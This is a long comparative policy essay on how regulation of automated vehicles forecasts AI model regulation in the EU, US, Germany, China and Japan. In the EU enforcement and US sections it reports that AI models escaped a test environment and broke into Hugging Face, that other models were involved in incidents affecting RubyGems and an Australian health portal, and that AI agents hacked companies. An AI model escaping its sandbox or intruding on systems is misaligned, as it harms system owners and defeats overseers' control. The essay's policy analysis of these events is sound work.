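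The Finnish, British and German governments all expected economic growth and a strong position in the world market. Finnish officials presented these goals almost as a matter of national survival. They allowed trials on the entire road network, and a new traffic law changed continuous yellow road lines to white because machine vision detects white more easily. British officials stressed cybersecurity and kept compensation for crashes within the existing insurance system. German officials stressed the country's carmakers, climate policy, personal data and ethical rules for algorithms. The researchers concluded that Finnish policy treats citizens as rule-following consumers, British policy as resilient users and German policy as people who need protection. They did not find citizens taking part as equal partners in any of the three countries.

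The German finding held up when the 2021 act, passed after the study, forbade software to weigh lives by personal characteristics. But the study draws its evidence of culture from the same policies that culture is supposed to explain. Its findings also depend on its choice of documents, since two of the six German ones are the ethics commission's report and a set of data protection recommendations. Mladenović and colleagues themselves warn against reading the contrasts as rigid traits of the three political cultures.

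An earlier comparison, Schreurs and Steuwer (2015) in *Autonomous Driving*, found that governments hoped for different benefits from automated driving. Americans presented it as a way to reduce more than 30,000 road deaths a year, while Japanese politicians, after a long economic slump, presented it as a source of competitiveness. Germans presented it as a feature of expensive cars, and Swedes as part of sustainable transport. These framings reflected each country's problems at the time more than any lasting habit, and they were a poor guide to the rules that followed. The United States, the country most concerned with safety, still has no federal standard for how an automated car drives. Schreurs and Steuwer also observed that the German government had done little to start a public debate. It appointed its ethics commission a year later.

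Public attitudes don't predict the rules any better. The 2023 review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* cites a study in which Japanese participants were broadly positive about automated vehicles, British participants neutral and German participants negative. But Germany passed a law on level 4 vehicles before Japan did.

Some recent papers use culture or regional models more loosely. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, attribute the original 60 km/h limit on level 3 systems to European regulatory culture, although Japan and Germany jointly led the drafting of the UN regulation that set it. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) uses Baidu's robotaxis to illustrate a "state-guided" Asian model. But Japan prepared its law in committees, a process that had little in common with China's city trials, so a single Asian model is not much use for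 forecasting.

### Four rival explanations

Inherited law is the most serious alternative to culture as an explanation. It predicts that countries will differ where their old vehicle laws and treaties differ, and will agree where they have no old law to extend. It also predicts that countries that trade many cars will wait for international rules. South Korea's government gave this explanation in the 2010s, when it blamed the lack of international standards for delaying its own, according to Taeihagh and Lim.

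*Transnational Policy Paradigm Change and Conflict* (Porter, 2011) helps explain why old vehicle law lasts by comparing attempts to harmonise vehicle safety standards with attempts to harmonise accounting standards. In accounting, most of the world moved towards international standards that resembled the American model. In vehicle safety, most countries outside North America moved towards European type approval. American and European habits were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Porter attributes much of the difference to physical investment. A new vehicle standard can require different tooling, laboratories and crash dummies, while a new accounting standard mostly requires new manuals and software.

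Porter gives culture some role, linking self-certification to American enthusiasm for markets and private lawsuits. On this view, culture may help explain why Americans and Europeans chose different systems decades ago, and the cost of changing them explains why they survived.

The interests of home industries explain these rules only in part. They would lead countries with large carmakers or software companies to legislate early and with light rules. Germany, France and Japan did legislate early, but California, home to Waymo and Zoox, has the most elaborate permit system of any American state, and German carmakers had no need for the clause on personal characteristics.

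A third possibility is that any country will tighten its rules after a shocking crash. The responses to the Cruise, Xiaomi and Wuhan incidents fit this well, but Arizona's does not. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Chen and colleagues recount that its software had detected her about six seconds before the collision but kept changing how it classified her. Eight years later Arizona still issues no permits. Crashes also do not determine how a government responds, since California's response to Cruise and China's to the Wuhan outage had little in common.

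If rivalry between the United States and China shapes their rules, both governments should loosen safety requirements for fear of falling behind and shut out each other's products. The evidence fits the second prediction better. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, and China bars foreign-owned companies from holding the mapping licence that automated cars need. The United States has eased its safety requirements, but China halted new permits despite the competition. The rivalry also explains little about Germany's ethics rules or Japan's committees.

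### California, Texas and Arizona

National culture cannot explain differences between states in the same country. California requires separate permission for each stage of testing and deployment, Texas requires one authorization, and Arizona requires none. These differences are as large as many between countries.

The rules in the nine states and the District of Columbia that Ahsan and colleagues compared do not divide along party lines. Washington, a Democratic state, lets companies certify themselves, while Republican Texas requires authorization in advance. This makes it harder to defend cultural theories by arguing that states have cultures of their own, although Vogel noticed that some progressive states had adopted rules like Europe's. Administrative capacity may also matter, because a permit system needs officials who can review applications and monitor companies afterwards. Ahsan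 and colleagues rate the workload of a permit system as high and that of Georgia's and North Carolina's approach as light.

Schreurs and Steuwer foresaw two possible forms of competition among states. In a "Delaware effect", states attract companies with lenient rules, and in a "California effect", they compete by setting more advanced standards. The recent moves by Texas and the District of Columbia towards permits are closer to the California effect. However, the change in Texas followed growing safety concerns, which fits an explanation based on crashes better than one based on competition.

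The states do share the federal system of self-certification and recalls. This is the most uniform feature of American regulation and the one that inherited law explains best.

### Japan and China since 2018

Taeihagh and Lim's 2018 survey provides a baseline for measuring change. They sorted nine governments by their strategy towards each risk. A preventive strategy avoids the risk, for instance by banning an activity. A control strategy accepts the risk and regulates it, and "light control" does so with voluntary guidelines. The remaining strategies were making systems robust to a range of accidents, adapting as the government learned, and not responding at all.

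Japan was the only government whose approach to safety was classed as purely preventive. Its draft test rules required a licensed driver who was always ready to brake, and police officers were to ride in the test cars. China was classed as partly preventive because drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and companies could not yet test in real traffic. The United States, Britain and the European Union were all classed as using light control.

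Anyone who ranked countries by strictness in 2018 and expected the ranking to last would have been badly wrong about Japan and China. Five years later Japan had a law for driverless services, and by 2026 China had thousands of robotaxis. The way each country made decisions changed much less. Japanese ministries still agreed on rules with industry in committees, and Chinese ministries still let cities run trials that the ministries could stop. American procedures were less stable. Texas began to require advance permission, and NHTSA began to set operating conditions for Zoox.

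The baseline is rough because the two researchers sorted countries by judgement, and the line between "control" and "light control" is not sharp. They also attributed stricter European testing to culture based on a single 2018 article, which described European tests as typically confined to private streets, fixed routes or very low speeds. That description does not fit Finland's open road network or Britain, which allowed tests on any public road without official approval.

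### The common UN text

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 have the same content across countries, while procedures vary. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. American and Chinese officials worked together on the global technical regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China's industry ministry says it led the drafting of the core content and contributed test data and dozens of proposals. Rivalry evidently did not prevent a joint text, though it may have encouraged each side to shape it.

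Earlier work under the same treaty produced little. Porter found that by late 2007, seven years after the treaty took effect, its parties had agreed on only five global regulations, and only the one on door locks mattered much to manufacturers. NHTSA administered more than 60 standards of its own. A whole driving system is much harder to regulate than a door lock, but no country had decades of equipment rules and factory tooling to protect for driving systems. This supports the explanation from inherited law, at least for the content of the rules.

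Kagan and Axelrad argued in 2000 that procedures are harder to harmonise than the content of rules, even when countries have similar legal requirements. The UN rules fit this argument but are not a clean test of it, because the global text leaves approval and enforcement to each country.

### Procedure more than strictness

These tests support only a narrower claim, that a country's regulatory habits help to predict who will make the rules, whom they will consult and what kind of argument will persuade them. Those habits are a poor guide to how strict the rules will be, because strictness varies between neighbouring states and changes within a few years, often after a crash. Even the claim about procedure is only moderately reliable, since American states changed their procedures and existing law explains five of the 11 correct predictions.

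The record of automated-vehicle regulation is not enough to separate the effects of habits from those of the institutions that maintain them. Japanese officials may consult carmakers because they believe in consensus, or because carmakers already have seats on the ministries' advisory committees. This is a serious gap in an explanation of national differences, but it matters less for a forecast, because many of the same parliaments, ministries and courts will also deal with AI.

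### What the car record forecasts for AI

The forecasts below extend the car record to general-purpose AI models, with a result that would count against each.

| | Forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress passes no general statute. Federal agencies issue guidance and reporting requirements, states write binding rules, and the two levels fight over preemption | A federal statute that displaces state AI laws |
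| European Union | Binding Union rules apply before release. Officials and companies settle most disputes by negotiation, and the Union eases requirements for some products before others | Voluntary codes alone, or frequent lawsuits by developers |
| Germany | Expert bodies that include industry shape any national additions, and officials justify them by human dignity | No German contribution beyond Union law, or one that officials defend mainly with estimates of harm |
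| China | Provisional rules come before a general statute, except where the centre sees a threat to national security. Ministries can halt approvals for all companies at once | A general AI statute before any trials |
| Japan | Companies and ministries agree on the content before the Diet votes, and guidance does more of the work than it did for cars | Strict duties imposed over industry's open objections |
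| All five | Strictness changes after visible failures. Governments agree on methods of testing more easily than on who approves a model | A stable ranking of countries from strict to lenient |

Existing traffic law forced Japan to legislate on automated driving, but no comparable law requires a human to supervise a language model. Kagan's original prediction of informal guidance is therefore more plausible for AI in Japan than it was for cars.

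The rival explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If inherited law produced the differences over cars, they should shrink for AI models. If governments protect home industries, the United States and China should be lenient towards their developers, while the European Union and Japan, which have fewer leading ones, should be freer to be strict. If rivalry drives the rules, Washington and Beijing should relax theirs at the same time. Comparing the Union and Japan should be especially informative, because their similar positions in the industry imply similar rules, while their regulatory habits imply a binding regulation in Brussels and negotiated guidance in Tokyo.

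## General-purpose AI rules in the United States and the European Union

The European Union has had binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The US Congress has passed none, so several states have written their own. Forecasts based on automated vehicle rules predicted roughly this pattern, but those rules were a poor guide to whether AI models would need approval before release. The EU requires approval for every driverless car and California requires permits for robotaxi services, yet neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

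### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the European Union, wherever it is based.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give the documents to the authorities on request. They must tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do. They need a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to recognise authors and publishers who have reserved their rights. They must also publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers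 who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is among the most powerful.

The Act identifies the most powerful models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

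A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the upper threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is still less capable than the leading ones, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Compute is easy to count but is a rough proxy for danger, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

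*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Systemic risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

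These duties don't extend to a customer who fine-tunes a developer's model to remove its safety training. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and removing safety training takes a tiny fraction of it.

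### Release without a certificate

Under type approval, a carmaker in the Union must wait for an authority to issue a certificate, whereas an AI model developer notifies the Commission, runs its own tests and releases the model. The developer is responsible for following the rules, and the authority acts afterwards if the developer breaks them. In this respect, the European rules for AI models resemble American self-certification for cars.

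The Act does require assessment before sale for "high-risk" AI systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that ranks job applicants. Developers assess most of these systems themselves, but some need an outside assessor. If one of those also comes under the AI Office's supervision, a 2026 amendment makes the Commission responsible for the assessment. The general-purpose model underneath such a system still needs no approval of its own.

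European standards bodies have not yet written detailed technical standards for these models, so developers may show that they comply by following a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter decide in advance which levels of risk they will not accept, and they send the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must find another way to persuade the Commission that they comply.

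The report to the AI Office resembles the safety case that driverless car companies prepare. However, a vehicle authority must accept the safety case before the car goes on sale, while a model can be on the market before the AI Office has finished reading the report.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Chinese journalist 高 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that it can also order a company to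 take a model off the market. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, compared with the total of about $2.1 million that Cruise was fined for its 2023 crash.

The law firm Sorainen reports that on 20 July the Commission adopted detailed procedures for testing models, including access through the interfaces that customers' software uses. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The Dutch vehicle authority spent more than a year and a half testing Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the AI Office cannot spend that long on every new model when developers release several a year.

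The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then and that the office now expects developers to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the Union, so this is an industry view.

Incident reporting is the weakest part of the system so far. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of this from a company blog post. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository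 of software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes such gaps partly to uncertainty over what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers results such as death, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that causes none of these may not count. California's regulators had a similar problem with Cruise.

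### Delays, and a separate track for vehicles

The European Union amended the AI Act before it fully applied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. The duties for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators split this law off from a larger package so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived.

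The law did not change when the rules for general-purpose models start to apply. It added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The Act leaves automated driving systems almost entirely to vehicle law, although they might seem obviously high-risk. Products listed in Section A of an annex, such as medical devices and toys, must meet the Act's requirements as well as their own product laws. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft. One of these, Article 107, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, requires the Commission to "take into account" the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight when it writes further vehicle rules on AI safety components. This wording leaves the Commission a great deal of freedom. The July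 2026 law also lets member states allow real-world tests of Section B systems if they first notify the Commission of the conditions.

A robotaxi in Hamburg therefore needs type approval and German permits, but no separate certificate under the AI Act. If its manufacturer builds the driving software on a general-purpose model, the model's developer still has its own duties under Articles 53 and 55.

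The July law also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Industries that already have their own approval systems can argue strongly that a second set of rules would duplicate the first, and machinery makers won that argument two years after the Act took effect. Developers of language models could not make the same argument because they had no older law to cite.

### Checking the European forecast

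The forecast for the Union was binding rules before release, settlement by negotiation, and requirements that ease for some products before others. It was wrong, or at best half right, about timing. Developers must prepare documents and assess risks before release, but they do not need an authority's approval. The Union's requirement that cars be approved before sale therefore seems to reflect inherited vehicle law more than a general European preference for prior approval. When legislators designed rules for general-purpose AI, which had no such law, they chose supervision after release.

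The forecast correctly predicted that the European Union would adopt binding rules for general-purpose AI. Voluntary codes alone would have counted against it, but the code of practice is only one way of meeting duties that bind every developer. The forecast was also right about the level of government that would regulate. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so their regulation is more centralised than that of automated driving, where member states keep control of traffic law and passenger services.

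Officials and companies have so far dealt with each other through drafting groups, the code and requests for information, as the forecast for the forum implied. This is weak evidence, because the AI Office has had the power to fine for only four months, and companies have the most reason to sue after a large fine. There is clearer evidence that the EU eased some requirements before others. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months and moved machinery to its own regime, but did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

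European officials again accept qualitative judgement as justification. Developers must argue that their models' risks are acceptable, but the Act sets no maximum probability of harm. However, which developers must make that argument depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models, so numbers matter more here than Jasanoff's account of Europe would suggest.

### Germany between ethics and industry

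Germany contributed to the Act before general-purpose models were an issue. In 2018 the federal government appointed a Data Ethics Commission, whose 16 members included academics, data protection officials and a manager from the main industry federation. In its October 2019 report, the commission put human dignity first among its principles. It proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do, with systems at the highest level banned, and urged the Union to legislate. The AI Act uses a similar ranking of risks. The commission was the same kind of body as the ethics commission on driverless cars and used the same kind of reasoning.

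The government took a very different position on the models themselves. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose models. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology, and they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish descriptions of their models, and there would be no penalties at first. Germany and France each had a young AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris. The final text imposed binding duties anyway, though the code of practice keeps part of the three governments' idea.

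Germany also had to decide who would enforce the Act at home. In February 2026, half a year after the Union's deadline, the cabinet approved a bill that gives most enforcement to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy. An independent chamber within the agency would supervise sensitive uses, such as those by the police. The bill adds no duties for developers of general-purpose models, and probably could not, because only the Commission supervises them.

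In November 2025 Germany and France asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. In 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz pressed for looser rules on AI in industry, and the transfer of machinery gave him part of what he wanted.

The forecast for Germany was that expert bodies would shape national additions and that officials would defend them by appealing to human dignity. It was wrong for general-purpose models, because Germany added nothing of its own and its officials appealed to competitiveness. The forecast fits the Data Ethics Commission, but that body finished its work before the forecast's subject existed. At Union level, the July 2026 law does cite dignity as a reason for banning sexual images made without consent. Perhaps governments appeal to dignity when software treats individual people badly, and find it less useful for risks as diffuse as those of a general-purpose model.

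German disputes over AI have also gone to court. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA. One would not expect this case from Kagan's comparison, but it fits the narrower claim that European companies seldom sue regulators, since both parties were private.

### Federal orders and voluntary tests

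An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 came closest to imposing a federal duty on American model developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure military supplies, and required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Executive orders are easy to revoke, and President Donald Trump revoked this one on returning to office in January 2025. A new order directed agencies to remove obstacles to AI development. Federal guidance on automated vehicles had changed in the same way in 2017.

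No federal law requires developers to submit models for testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews by federal agencies of new frontier models, the most capable ones (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government has also relied on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give affected companies no due process, so it wants Congress to legislate.

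Even a compulsory test might change little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the agency missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allowed. The 36 people in Brussels face the same problem.

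### What the states require

California's first attempt at a law on frontier models, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York passed the similar RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois has since enacted a law on frontier models too.

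| | European AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or developers with the heaviest duties | Models presumed to carry systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Main duty | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
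| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The state laws are disclosure laws. No California official can refuse or withdraw permission for a model, whereas the DMV can do so for a robotaxi service. Each company chooses its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. SB 53 stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on the same subject, as state law does for driverless cars.

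CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the European Act up to June 2026. It finds that broad agreement is forming, but that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. State lawmakers are becoming more impatient. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents in which AI agents hacked companies "a warning shot". They asked companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, but the request has no legal force.

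### Attempts to override the states

Congress has tried to override state AI laws more often than state rules for automated vehicles. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that ten years was far too long for a technology that changes so fast and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

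Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a statute or a court victory.

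In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call, it would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let them regulate how people use the models. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. They would also have to say whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Her office also said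 that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards.

The line between regulating AI development and regulating its use resembles the traditional American division between federal vehicle rules and state driving rules, and it is even less clear for language models than for automated driving systems. A state that requires chatbots to refuse to help users harm themselves is regulating use, but the developer may have to retrain its model to comply.

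Safety groups criticized the draft from the start. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum protections set by state laws into a federal maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify preempting state laws.

On 23 July, according to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the bill generally preserves the states' authority over the use of AI. It also praises the sponsors for leaving technical safety standards out of the statute, because they would soon be out of date there.

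A Senate draft from September goes further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It was one of dozens of AI bills before Congress that month (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None had become law by early December.

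Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard.

### Lawsuits in place of rules

Americans have taken to court some disputes over AI that Europeans have handled through the Act. Both California and the Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, sued California over its version at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets. In Europe it objected by not signing the transparency and copyright chapters of the code. The Union also requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, while in the United States authors sued Anthropic over pirated books and won a settlement of $1.5 billion in 2025.

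Two lawsuits filed in autumn 2026 make opposing complaints about the pace of AI development. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued the same companies and Meta in San Francisco, seeking to halt the development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

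If both suits succeeded, developers could be liable both for slowing down together and for failing to stop. Either suit may fail long before trial, and a judge might well doubt that a consumer law lets a court halt a whole line of research. The suits are still useful evidence of regulatory style, because opponents who cannot get a statute through Congress have asked judges to decide instead, as Kagan expects of the American system.

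### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei has moved from asking for transparency to asking for federal control. In June 2026 he argued that Trump's voluntary reviews should become mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out a fuller plan for the leading developers, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators inside the companies and a power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would have companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

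The power to block training would let officials intervene earlier than any vehicle authority does, since a carmaker can build any car it likes as long as it does not sell it or drive it on public roads. Amodei reasons that a model can be dangerous inside the company that made it. The July incident at Hugging Face supports this point, since the models that broke in were still in testing.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, December 2026). The charge has some merit, because only rich companies can easily afford resident evaluators and long waits. But a plan that applies only to the leading developers would burden Anthropic and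 its largest rivals first. A better objection is that the plan depends on evaluators the government does not yet have.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Companies acting alone cannot slow the field much, which strengthens the argument for legislation. The antitrust suit matters for the same reason, since it may be illegal for competitors to agree on a slowdown.

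### Checking the American forecast

The forecast for the United States was that Congress would pass no general AI statute, states would adopt binding rules, and the two levels of government would fight over preemption. All three predictions have held so far. This is better evidence for regulatory habits than the same result for cars, because no earlier federal law had divided authority over AI models. But the Constitution had already divided authority in general terms, so the result does not show whether habit or the constitutional structure produced it. A statute like the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft could still prove the forecast wrong within a year.

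The prediction that AI would face federal reporting requirements proved wrong. NHTSA's crash-reporting order is based on a statute, but the reporting duty for AI was based on a presidential order and ended when the president who signed it left office.

The rules for automated vehicles were also a poor guide to whether AI models would need approval before release. California did not license models, although the spread of state permits for driverless vehicles might have suggested it would. States had licensed drivers for a century before they licensed software to drive, but no state agency had ever licensed anything like a language model. Existing law therefore seems to explain prior approval in the United States, as it does in the European Union.

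Courts play a larger role in AI than they did in the Cruise case, because regulators have no permits to withdraw and people who want to stop a developer have to sue. Kagan and Axelrad's prediction about where disputes are settled was wrong for automated driving but looks right for AI, although the autumn's lawsuits have not yet produced a ruling.

American lawmakers still rely on numbers, defining covered companies by revenue, covered models by compute and a catastrophe by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But within those limits, each developer decides how much risk is too much and explains its choice in prose, much as its European counterpart does under the code of practice.

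## General-purpose AI rules in China and Japan

A Chinese company has to satisfy a regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public, which neither the European Union nor California requires. Japan amended two binding statutes to let cars drive themselves, but its 2025 AI law contains no fines.

### Who must file in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content. They apply to any service that generates text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. This exemption would have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing.

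Providers are responsible for what their services generate, much as a website is for what it publishes. They must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prevent illegal content such as calls to subvert the state. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. Regulators interpret this phrase broadly and generally apply it to every chatbot and image generator open to the public, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the filing process in spring 2024.

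### A filing that works like a licence

The filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company launch first and file within ten working days. For generative AI, the CAC added a second, much harder procedure that the measures do not describe. The company submits a report on its own safety tests, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts for the CAC's provincial office so that officials or their contractors can question the model before release. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but this cycle can last a long time.

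Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, although the procedures kept changing and the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) also describes the Chinese system as licensing. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A wait that long suggests that companies have to do more than notify the regulator.

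### What the regulators test

The tests follow a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern breaches of socialist core values, such as inciting separatism and spreading false information, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

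The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and updates them every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them and check the model's answers by hand and with software. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of every listed risk. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

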